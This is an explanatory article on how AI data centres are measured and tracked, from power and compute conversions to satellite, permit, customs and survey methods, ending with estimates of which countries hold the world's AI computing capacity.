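# Where new AI data centres are being built, and what that says about future computing capacity

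## What is an AI data centre, and how is its size measured?

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them working. Companies have used data centres for decades to store files, process payments and host websites. AI data centres are newer and mainly house chips specialised for training and running artificial intelligence. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI. Construction sites are therefore an early but imperfect guide to which countries will have computing capacity two or three years later.

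There is no official register of AI data centres, so anyone counting them has to choose a definition. Epoch AI counts a group of neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or an operator. As a rule of thumb, it treats buildings less than 10 km apart as neighbouring, and they need not be networked together. By this definition, a campus of eight halls is one data centre, though a property company might well list it as eight.

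### What the buildings contain

The processors in an ordinary data centre handle many kinds of task, whereas AI chips specialise in doing enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, extremely fast. The leading examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven that never switches off, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized server, contains 72 such chips, so the chips alone need about 72 kilowatts (kW). A cabinet in an ordinary data centre commonly draws less than 10 kW.

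Practically all of that electricity turns into heat, so the building needs extensive cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units so large that they usually stand on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators (mostly diesel), and a substation that brings in power from the grid. Some sites also have behind-the-meter generation, which is power plants that supply the site directly rather than through the public grid.

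The sites in Epoch AI's database range from under 50 megawatts (MW), enough power for a small city such as Albany, New York, to more than 1,000 MW, enough for San Diego. AI accounts for only part of the world's data centre capacity. The property consultancy JLL estimates the total at 103 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) and expects it to reach 200 GW by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that AI's share was "roughly tens of gigawatts" in late 2025. A national figure for all data centres may therefore be a poor guide to AI capacity.

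AI companies use these sites for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training means building a model by having thousands of chips adjust its internal numbers over weeks. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so it helps to have many of them in one place with very fast links between them. This is why Epoch AI tracks the record for a single site and connects larger sites with more capable models. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. Each request occupies a small group of chips for a short time, so a company can spread inference over many sites. Inference depends more than training on memory and communication between chips, and less on raw arithmetic. Most large sites can do both, and outsiders often cannot tell which one a site is being used for.

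### Power, and why one site has several sizes

Companies and officials usually state the size of a data centre in megawatts, but figures in that unit or a closely related one can refer to at least four different quantities.

IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw. Facility power is what the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Engineers normally quote PUE as an average over a year, and Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. For capacity, the peak PUE matters more, and it is a little higher because cooling draws the most power on hot days. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that run the largest cloud networks) and 1.4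 for other operators.

Neither figure says how much electricity a site actually uses. Chips sit idle at times and equipment needs maintenance, so average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. Energy per year is that average multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, and it is the figure that appears in national electricity statistics, in terawatt-hours (TWh). Take a site with 100 MW of IT power:

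| Measure | Size of the site | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the AI chips alone | about 57 MW | IT power ÷ 1.74 |
| IT power | 100 MW | starting point |
| Facility power | 120–140 MW | IT power × peak PUE of 1.2–1.4 |
| Average consumption | 72–112 MW | 60–80% of facility power |
| Energy per year | 0.6–1.0 TWh | average consumption × 8,760 hours |
| Capital cost | about $3.8 billion | $38 billion per GW of IT power |

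This site can correctly be called a 140 MW site by a developer counting facility power or a 100 MW site by an analyst counting IT power. In early December 2026, the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database had a total of 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. Comparing the first total with the second as if they were the same measure would show about 30% growth even if nothing had been built.

The cost line comes from Epoch AI's cost model, in which $26 billion of the $38 billion pays for servers and networks and the other $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The total is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The model does not adjust these averages for local wages or tax breaks, but they can be used to make a rough estimate of capacity when a government announces a sum of money and no megawatts.

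### From megawatts to compute

AI developers want a site for its compute, the capacity of its chips to perform calculations, whereas power measures what goes into the site. Chips differ too much for a simple count to be very useful, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 8-bit numbers. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is rated about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e.

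To get from power to chips, one has to allow for everything else that the IT power feeds. A server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and a hall contains further IT equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 these overheads together come to about 1.74 watts of IT power for each watt of chip power. Of 100 MW, then, some 57 MW reaches the AI chips, 30 MW goes to the rest of the servers and 12 MW to other IT equipment. The calculation for a site full of H100s, which have a rated power of 700 watts, is:

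Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × 1.74)

100,000,000 W ÷ (700 W × 1.74) ≈ 82,000 chips = 82,000 H100e

The same 100 MW gives quite different results with other chips. The power ratings and speeds below come from Epoch AI's table of chip production.

| Chip | Power per chip | H100e per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 400 W | 0.32 | 144,000 | 45,000 |
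| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 W | 0.67 | 115,000 | 77,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.00 | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 W | 0.93 | 151,000 | 140,000 |

The factor of 1.74 is an approximation here. Epoch AI applies it to servers from companies other than Nvidia and calculates the figure for each Nvidia server from that server's data sheet, so the two Nvidia rows could be somewhat inaccurate.

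Compute per megawatt varies in the same way at real sites. In December 2026, the largest site by IT power was Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW. The largest by compute was Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.11 million H100e from 946 MW. New Carlisle had 818,000 H100e, or about 79,000 per 100 MW, close to the figure in the Trainium2 row above. That match is not independent confirmation, since Epoch AI's site estimates rest largely on the same arithmetic. Three sites that rely mainly on newer Nvidia chips had between 118,000 and 124,000 H100e per 100 MW: Colossus 2, Oracle's Stargate site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Compute per megawatt also differs between countries, above all where export controls, the government rules on which chips may be sold abroad, keep the best chips out.

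The speeds and numbers of Nvidia chips can each be misread by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the arithmetic. These speeds are twice those that apply to most uses. Chip counts are ambiguous because a GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" in a press release might refer to 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, the smaller number is usually correct.

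H100e is also a theoretical rating, and real performance can differ from it. The gap is widest for inference, where memory and the links between chips can matter as much as arithmetic speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. H100e therefore understates growth in the number of users a country's chips can serve. It is a better measure for training, where most leading developers appear to use 8-bit numbers.

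### The stages of a project

A site passes through a series of stages before it computes anything, and most disagreements between published totals come from counting at different ones.

| Stage | What has happened | Figures that count it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company or government has named a place, a size or a sum | Headline investment totals and planned gigawatts |
| Permitted | Local authorities have approved the buildings or generators | Permit records, often as generator capacity |
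| Land cleared | Earthworks have begun | Counts of sites under construction |
| Roofed | The building shells are up | Counts of halls from satellite images |
| Connected to power | The grid or an on-site plant can supply the site | Grid operators' and developers' figures for connected megawatts |
| Filled with chips | Servers are in place | Installed H100e; chip sales run somewhat ahead of this |
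| Running | The site trains or serves models | Electricity consumption and operational compute |

The "pipeline" consists of data centre projects that have been announced, permitted or started but are not yet operating. A pipeline total can include both projects that have only been announced and projects that are nearly finished, so it means little without a breakdown by stage.

Capacity totals depend heavily on which stage of development they measure. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, identified 93 large "AI factories" with about 50 GW of projected capacity. A few weeks later, Epoch AI's database listed 96 sites with 19.6 GW of facility power. The two lists may not cover the same sites, but the totals differ mainly because the agency counts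 projected capacity, while Epoch AI counts present capacity. Epoch AI also tracks planned sites, but only once construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely.

The order in the table is not strict. Large campuses open hall by hall over months or years, so chips can be running in one part of a site before construction has started in another. Chips can also arrive before there is electricity to run them, in which case they are stored unused in a warehouse but still appear in sales statistics.

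### How much AI compute the world has

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Of these, about 16 million were running on that date if a chip takes one quarter to go from delivery to operation, or about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took around three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which favours the higher figure. But Nvidia may book a sale to a server maker well before the final customer takes delivery, which would favour the lower one.

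The accumulated stock of computing capacity tripled in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that new capacity, measured as the compute of the chips sold each quarter, has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

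At the end of 2025, 16 million H100e were in operation. If that grew by 2.6 to 3 times over the following year, the world now has 42 to 48 million at the end of 2026. An estimate based on individual sites is lower. With as much compute per gigawatt as New Carlisle and Abilene, the 15.1 GW in Epoch AI's database would hold 12 to 19 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's operational AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The 46% figure implies a world total of 26 to 41 million. A reasonable round estimate is about 40 million H100e, though it could easily be wrong by a third. If the total is 40 million, Colossus 2 holds nearly 3% of the world's AI compute, and a 100 MW site with recent Nvidia chips holds about 0.3%.

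Compute grows faster than power because chips improve. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year, while the record for compute has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. The ratio of compute to power has therefore grown by a little over 40% a year, almost exactly the rate at which leading chips have become more energy-efficient. If that rate holds, a gigawatt of capacity that opens in late 2028 will contain about twice the compute of one that opens today, so the total gigawatts planned across different years is not a reliable measure of total compute.

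## How can outsiders tell what is being built?

Companies often announce what a data centre will cost or how large it will eventually be, but they seldom publish how many chips are running in it. Outsiders have to infer this, mainly in four ways: studying sites one at a time, listing all data centres and picking out the ones that run AI, following chips through customs records, and surveying developers and their tenants. Each method misses different things, so a country can look strong by one measure and weak by another.

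### Studying sites one at a time

Epoch AI's database is probably the most detailed public source of this kind. Its researchers start from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other databases. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, they scanned satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

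Finding sites this way favours large projects that attract attention. Epoch AI also accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, to make its coverage more balanced, and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Adding up its sites by country therefore does not give national totals.

Once the researchers have a location, they use two kinds of satellite image. Images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme, are free and frequent but coarse, though detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count the fans on a cooling unit, researchers need pixels of 30 cm or less, and Epoch AI buys such images or pays for a satellite to take new ones. Prices range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Drone video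 and thermal images sometimes help to show whether a finished site is running.

Permits can describe what images cannot show, especially buildings that do not exist yet. An American data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air when they run. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application often includes blueprints, an address and the owner's name. Developers often size the generators to carry the whole site at peak load, so the generators' total capacity is a first estimate of facility power. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI sites have far less backup capacity than their peak load. Plans also change after a company files them. For example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

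#### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

The size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power a data hall can use, since that power ends up as heat. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The IT power of the site is then:

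IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting add to the heat from computers. Because of this extra heat, cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and facility power. Dividing cooling capacity by the overhead gives IT power, and multiplying that by peak PUE gives facility power.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, allowed a direct check of the model. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts:

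144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only the first step of the calculation. The permit gives no information on the cooling overhead or the chips inside.

Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and its estimates were nearly perfect for both. Where it had some other reference value, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. This range overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned it on the same reference data. A further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 100 MW, there is about a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside 71–140 MW.

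Checking an estimate against several independent sources makes it much more reliable. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power per building, some based on direct reports and others on the cooling equipment or the chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. If it had only had the highest estimate, it would have overestimated the power by 29%.

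The largest known error came from misidentifying equipment. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller mistake of the same kind could easily go unnoticed. The model does not apply to Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans on the outside, yet one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

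#### From power to chips, and from sites to the world

Images do not show what kind of chip a building contains. Unless a company discloses the chip type, Epoch AI assumes that the site holds whatever its owner was buying one quarter earlier. It therefore assumes a mixture of TPU v6e and TPUv7 chips for a Google site that opens in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025. The assumption is reasonable on average but could be badly wrong for any one site. Who uses a site is often secret too, because AI developers rent capacity from cloud companies under private contracts.

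Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because it is hard to extract from them the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show chips, but defends their use for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Its study of two sites, Khazna's in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and Colossus in Memphis, found inconsistencies between company announcements and the activity visible from above. The researcher who wrote it had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the assessment is not fully independent. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because images are good evidence that a building exists and of roughly how much power it can use, but weak evidence of its compute.

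Site studies have quickly come to cover more of the world's AI capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that an earlier dataset, which relied on public reports, captured only 10–20% of it. Epoch AI's present database opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, all of them American, and about 15% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By July 2026 it had more than 60 sites, including some still under construction, and about 27% (Liang, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, 2026). By 3 December 2026 it covered the 46% mentioned earlier. When a country's total in the database rises, part of the increase may therefore be older capacity that the researchers have only just found.

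The 46% has a wide margin of error because both the compute that Epoch AI has located and the world total are estimates. For Nvidia and AMD, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. For Google, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. For Amazon, it starts from Epoch AI's own estimate that two campuses held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and assumes that this was about half of all those in existence, which gives 2.5 million. An error at those two campuses would therefore affect both the located compute and the world total. The database probably misses many sites below 100 MW, which individually attract little notice but could add up to a significant amount of compute.

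### An inventory of nearly 10,000 data centres

Outsiders can also find AI sites by listing every data centre and then working out which ones run AI. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* to estimate AI's greenhouse gas emissions. They gathered more than 27,000 pieces of public evidence from operators, governments, utilities and other sources. After removing duplicates and counting buildings on the same campus as one facility, they had a list of 9,946 facilities.

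Public records rarely state whether a data centre runs AI. The researchers found some sign of it at 451 facilities, and 181 of these met their standard for confirmed AI sites. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of data centres with and without AI, but the researchers had no confirmed examples without it. A facility with no evidence of AI may belong to a company that discloses little. The researchers therefore treated all the other facilities as unknown, an approach called positive-unlabelled learning.

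They trained a gradient-boosted decision tree, a model that combines many small sets of yes-or-no questions, to recognise what the 181 sites have in common. Its inputs were power capacity, the power of each rack of servers, the type of cooling, the use of liquid cooling, PUE and the size of the facility. The researchers then simplified the patterns it found into threshold rules that a person can read, and tested these on companies the model had not seen. Their measure was enrichment:

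Enrichment = share of confirmed AI sites among the facilities a rule selects ÷ share of confirmed AI sites among all facilities tested

For example, if 2% of all facilities are confirmed AI sites and 10% of those a rule selects are, the enrichment is 10% divided by 2%, or 5. A high value means the rule is better than chance at selecting confirmed AI sites. It does not show how many of the selected but unconfirmed facilities run AI, or how many AI sites the rule misses.

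The researchers give borderline facilities partial weight. They repeated the classification 5,000 times with random disturbances, so a facility classified as AI in 60% of the runs, for example, has a weight of 0.6. They warn that this weight is neither a calibrated probability nor the share of the facility's electricity that goes to AI.

The researchers used each facility's reported power where available. Otherwise, they estimated it from the number of racks, the floor area or, as one of the last resorts, the number of chips. To convert power into annual electricity use, they accounted for how likely an unfinished project is to open, how full a new site is, and how heavily it runs.

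The resulting estimate of AI data centres' electricity use in 2024 was 57.2 TWh, with a range of 54.8 to 59.1 TWh. This range understates the uncertainty about AI's total electricity use because it accounts for unknowns in power, timing and utilisation but holds the AI weights assigned to facilities fixed. Whether a facility runs AI at all is probably a larger unknown.

The inventory also shows why the number of data centres in a country is a poor guide to its compute. A country with hundreds of data centres can have less AI compute than one with a single large campus. Based on published plans, Xie and colleagues expect 391 AI sites to make up 4% of the world's data centres in 2030 and 29% of their power capacity, or about 124 MW per AI site and 12 MW per other facility on average. Epoch AI's 96 sites are equal in number to about 1% of the inventory, but hold nearly half of the world's AI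 compute on its central estimate. Compute also varies widely among large AI sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Following the chips through customs

Outsiders can use customs records to track chips instead of buildings. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the processor to its memory and mounting both on a base, so most of the world's supply leaves from one place. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer makes use of this. The explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced on 27 October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic chip production to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone.

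Counting chip shipments has one main advantage over site studies, which is that it includes chips in small or obscure data centres that nobody has photographed. It also requires converting shipments into compute, since the two can differ. By the explorer's estimate, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute. Customs records track chips only as far as the border, so they don't show which building a chip went to or whether that building has electricity.

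A more basic difficulty is that trade codes classify products by general type. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives the example of an iPhone shipped from China, which customs officers record as a phone regardless of the chips inside. Similarly, AI chips usually cross borders inside servers or on circuit boards, under codes that also cover ordinary computer equipment.

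Two countries can also put the same goods under different codes. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared American and Taiwanese records for July 2025 in three categories that contain AI hardware. Both sides reported about $13 billion of trade in total, but the US recorded most of it under one code, while Taiwan recorded more under each of the other two. Following a single code would give quite different figures from the two countries' records, so the Federal Reserve's economists add together three codes for servers, graphics cards and parts.

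#### Assembly hubs and re-exports

Chips often pass through several countries before they reach a data centre. Mexico's imports from Taiwan, for example, rose by 146% in the year to June 2026, led by computer servers, according to S&P Global (2026). But Mexico also exports a growing number of servers, which means much of this equipment was not for Mexican data centres. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a paper on American trade data, found that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in AI-related products.

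Suppose a factory in Mexico imports $10 billion of parts from Taiwan, assembles them and sends $11 billion of finished servers to Texas. Adding up all imports counts the same chips twice. Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports gives minus $1 billion, because the servers are worth more than the parts, which would be misleading if a few servers had stayed in Mexico. A reliable count requires tracking the chips themselves, or at least adjusting for the value added along the way. Similarly, goods passing through Dutch ports to other countries can appear in trade records as Dutch imports.

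Some traders deliberately hide the destination. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers could have created the $3.2 billion gap by declaring the goods to Chinese customs and concealing them from Malaysian customs. The gap does not prove smuggling, because honest records can also disagree, as the American and Taiwanese figures show.

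Epoch AI relies on criminal indictments and press reports to estimate total smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out the foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent.

Chips that a country makes and installs at home never cross a border, so a count based on customs data has to add them from other sources. These sources disagree widely about Huawei's Ascend chips. The US Commerce Department put production in 2025 at 200,000, whereas SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected about 800,000. The estimate by You and colleagues is a total of about 800,000. They think the low figure may include only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

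### Commercial surveys

Research firms and property consultancies have counted data centres since long before the AI boom. They design their counts around what their clients need to know, which differs from firm to firm.

| Firm | Typical clients | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| CBRE and JLL, property consultancies | Landlords, developers, tenants and investors | Space for lease, vacancies, signed leases and construction in the main markets |
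| Synergy Research Group | Cloud and telecoms companies and their suppliers | Hyperscalers' data centres and companies' market shares |
| BloombergNEF | Energy companies and investors | Data centre capacity and its effect on electricity demand |
| Sightline Climate | Investors and companies in energy | Announced projects, their power supply and their progress |
| SemiAnalysis | Chip, cloud and investment firms | Power capacity and chips at individual sites |

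Brokers such as CBRE and JLL arrange leases, so they know which halls have tenants and which are still empty, something satellite images can't show. But their leasing figures leave out the sites that companies build for themselves, which include many of the largest AI data centres. The brokers also earn fees from data centre deals, so they have a commercial interest in a strong market. This is a reason to rely more on their figures for signed leases than on their forecasts.

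The totals differ mainly because the firms count projects at different stages and include different kinds of data centre. A developer might announce a 500 MW campus, lease 100 MW of IT power in it to a cloud company, and have 60 MW running so far. A tracker of announcements would record 500 MW, a leasing survey would record 100 MW, and an energy analyst measuring present demand would record 60 MW plus cooling. Each figure would be right, but someone who combined the three lists could count part of the campus three times. On scope, JLL's world total of 103 GW includes every kind of data centre, whereas Xie and colleagues found 13.8 GW of AI capacity in 2024.

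Outsiders usually cannot settle such differences, because the lists behind the headline figures are available only to paying customers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that SemiAnalysis, which also uses satellite images, sells its site-by-site model to companies and does not publish it. Its work is probably the closest commercial equivalent to Epoch AI's, but readers who see only a quoted total cannot check the individual sites.

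Surveys are more useful for judging where the market is heading. *Reports* (Vincent, 2026), a trade press article published in August, brought together new research by Synergy, JLL and the Uptime Institute, a data centre advisory body. The three organisations count different things, but their research supported the same conclusion, that construction and investment were still accelerating while power, labour and local opposition were holding projects back.

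### Which countries are hardest to see?

The United States is the easiest country to study from outside. Many local governments put permits online, grid operators announce large new loads, and companies disclose a lot to investors. Elsewhere, researchers often have only satellite images and press releases, which are enough to follow a building under construction but not to learn how many more its owner is planning. Counts therefore overstate the US share of future capacity even more than its share of present capacity.

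Images are also harder to read in some countries. In hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors to control its temperature, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Chinese substations are often indoors too, and water-cooled chillers are generally indoors in any country. Smaller data centres can occupy existing city buildings and have no distinctive outline. Site studies therefore probably miss more of them in a dense place like Singapore than in Texas.

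Customs records are useful for countries that import all their AI chips and install them at home. They are a poor guide to Mexico and Malaysia, where equipment passes through on its way elsewhere, and to Taiwan, where chips can go from the factory to a local data centre without crossing a border. Surveys by property firms are likely to be weakest where the state or a few large companies build for their own use, because there is little leasing to survey.

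China's capacity is hard to measure by any method. The Federal Reserve treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information. Liang reported that in July 2026 only three of the 60 or so sites in Epoch AI's database were Chinese. The inventory by Xie and colleagues puts China's share of the world's AI power capacity in 2030 at about 5%, while the customs method puts its share of the compute acquired since 2022 at about 10%. China's share of power should be the larger of the two, because its chips generally deliver less compute per watt. Some of the gap arises because American companies publish more of their plans for 2030, but the inventory has very likely missed Chinese sites as well.

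Customs records are the better guide to China, but smuggling and uncertain domestic production make them less reliable there than elsewhere, so independent cross-checks are valuable. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that China has obtained by any route. A companion article by Nick Corvino infers China's compute from what its companies would need to train their models and serve their users. This second method doesn't use shipping records, so smuggling can't distort it, but it depends on guesses about how efficiently the models run.

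## Which countries have AI computing capacity, and which are adding it?

The United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute, China about 10%, and all other countries together roughly a fifth. Estimates of the US share are fairly consistent, but those for China vary widely. Two recent estimates of China's AI capacity in 2030 differ more than tenfold. Because China is the second-largest host, much of that uncertainty carries over to any world total.

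### Capacity in place

Epoch AI's estimate, the broadest available, uses customs records. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute countries have acquired since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Xie and colleagues measured power instead of chips, and for an earlier date, 2024. They identified 13.8 GW of AI capacity, of which the US had 9.2 GW.

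Other counts cover data centres of every kind. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual collection of statistics about AI, puts the number in the US at 5,427. S&P Global, a financial data company, estimates their power capacity.

| What the figure counts | Date | World | US | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of AI chips acquired since 2022 (share) | Published October 2026 | 100% | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
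| Performance of known AI supercomputers (share) | March 2025 | 100% | about 75% | about 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Power capacity of AI data centres | 2024 | 13.8 GW | 9.2 GW (67%) | – | Xie and colleagues |
| Power capacity of all data centres | March 2026 | – | 62.2 GW | 34.0 GW | S&P Global |
| Number of data centres of all kinds | 2026 edition | – | 5,427 | – | Stanford AI Index |

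China has more than half as much data centre power as the US, but only about a seventh as much AI compute. Both figures can be right because most data centre capacity in China serves ordinary computing, and Chinese AI chips are generally slower. Using total data centre capacity to measure AI capacity would therefore make China look about four times as strong, relative to the US, as it does in the chip records.

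The count of 5,427 data centres is even less useful. Dividing S&P Global's 62.2 GW by that count gives an average of about 11 MW per data centre, roughly a hundredth of the size of the largest AI sites.

The two US shares for AI alone, 72% and 67%, differ for several reasons. American sites tend to have newer chips, so the US share of compute should be higher than its share of power. The estimates also cover different dates. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so most of the chips in Epoch AI's total were not yet running in 2024. Xie and colleagues also leave out facilities they could not classify, whereas chip shipments count wherever the chips end up. Given these differences, a gap of five percentage points is small, and the US share is probably the most reliable national figure in this field.

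Estimates of capacity across all data centres agree much less closely. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* puts about half of the world's capacity in the Americas and about 90% of that in the US. That would give the US about 46 GW of JLL's 103 GW world total, a quarter less than S&P Global estimates. JLL estimates 32 GW for all of Asia and the Pacific, while S&P Global estimates 34 GW for China alone, so the two firms must be counting different things.

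#### The other fifth

The countries outside the US and China have about 18% of the compute in Epoch AI's estimate, but it is hard to say how much each has. Europe has little for its wealth. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together appeared to contain less computing power than Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. That site has about 2% of the world's compute at the end of 2026. Europe's true share must be higher than the reported sites suggest, since many smaller ones go unreported, but it would take a great many of them to raise it much.

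A smaller country's position can depend heavily on how an AI site is defined, as it does for South Korea. In the inventory by Xie and colleagues, South Korea, the US and China used the most electricity for AI in 2024, together accounting for 45.5 of the world's 57.2 TWh. Yet Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list South Korea, along with Australia and Italy, among the US allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Xie and colleagues classify facilities partly by their power and cooling, so their inventory could include a large, modern Korean data centre that would not appear on a list of known chip clusters.

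The largest sites are all in the United States. Epoch AI's latest update covers 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power. It raises the figure for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 MW, which puts the site ahead of New Carlisle in power as well as compute. The five sites with the most compute are Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, which together have 4.85 million H100e. If the world has about 40 million H100e and China has a tenth of that, these five sites have slightly more compute than all of China.

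### How the shares have changed since 2019

The US led in AI computing capacity before the current building boom, but its lead has not grown steadily. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers about 500 systems, the US had about 70% of total performance at the start of 2019 and China had about 20%. China's share rose to about 40% by the start of 2022, then fell to 15% by March 2025, when the US had 75%.

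China's peak in 2022 may not be real. The researchers are unsure because their coverage was so low that one more system could change the shares considerably. The totals were also very small by today's standards. The leading system in June 2021, China's Sunway OceanLight, had about as much performance as 6,000 H100s, while Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025. A single system also affects the later shares. Without Colossus, the US share would fall from 75% to about 70% and China's would rise from about 16% to 19%.

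The gap between the two countries also depends on the unit. The shares above measure performance with 16-bit numbers, in which the US had about five times as much as China in March 2025. In H100e, the US had 850,000, nearly eight times China's 110,000, and the European Union had 50,000. H100e is based on each chip's speed in the shortest number format it supports. Chips without a faster 8-bit mode therefore score lower, and China's systems probably contained more of these chips.

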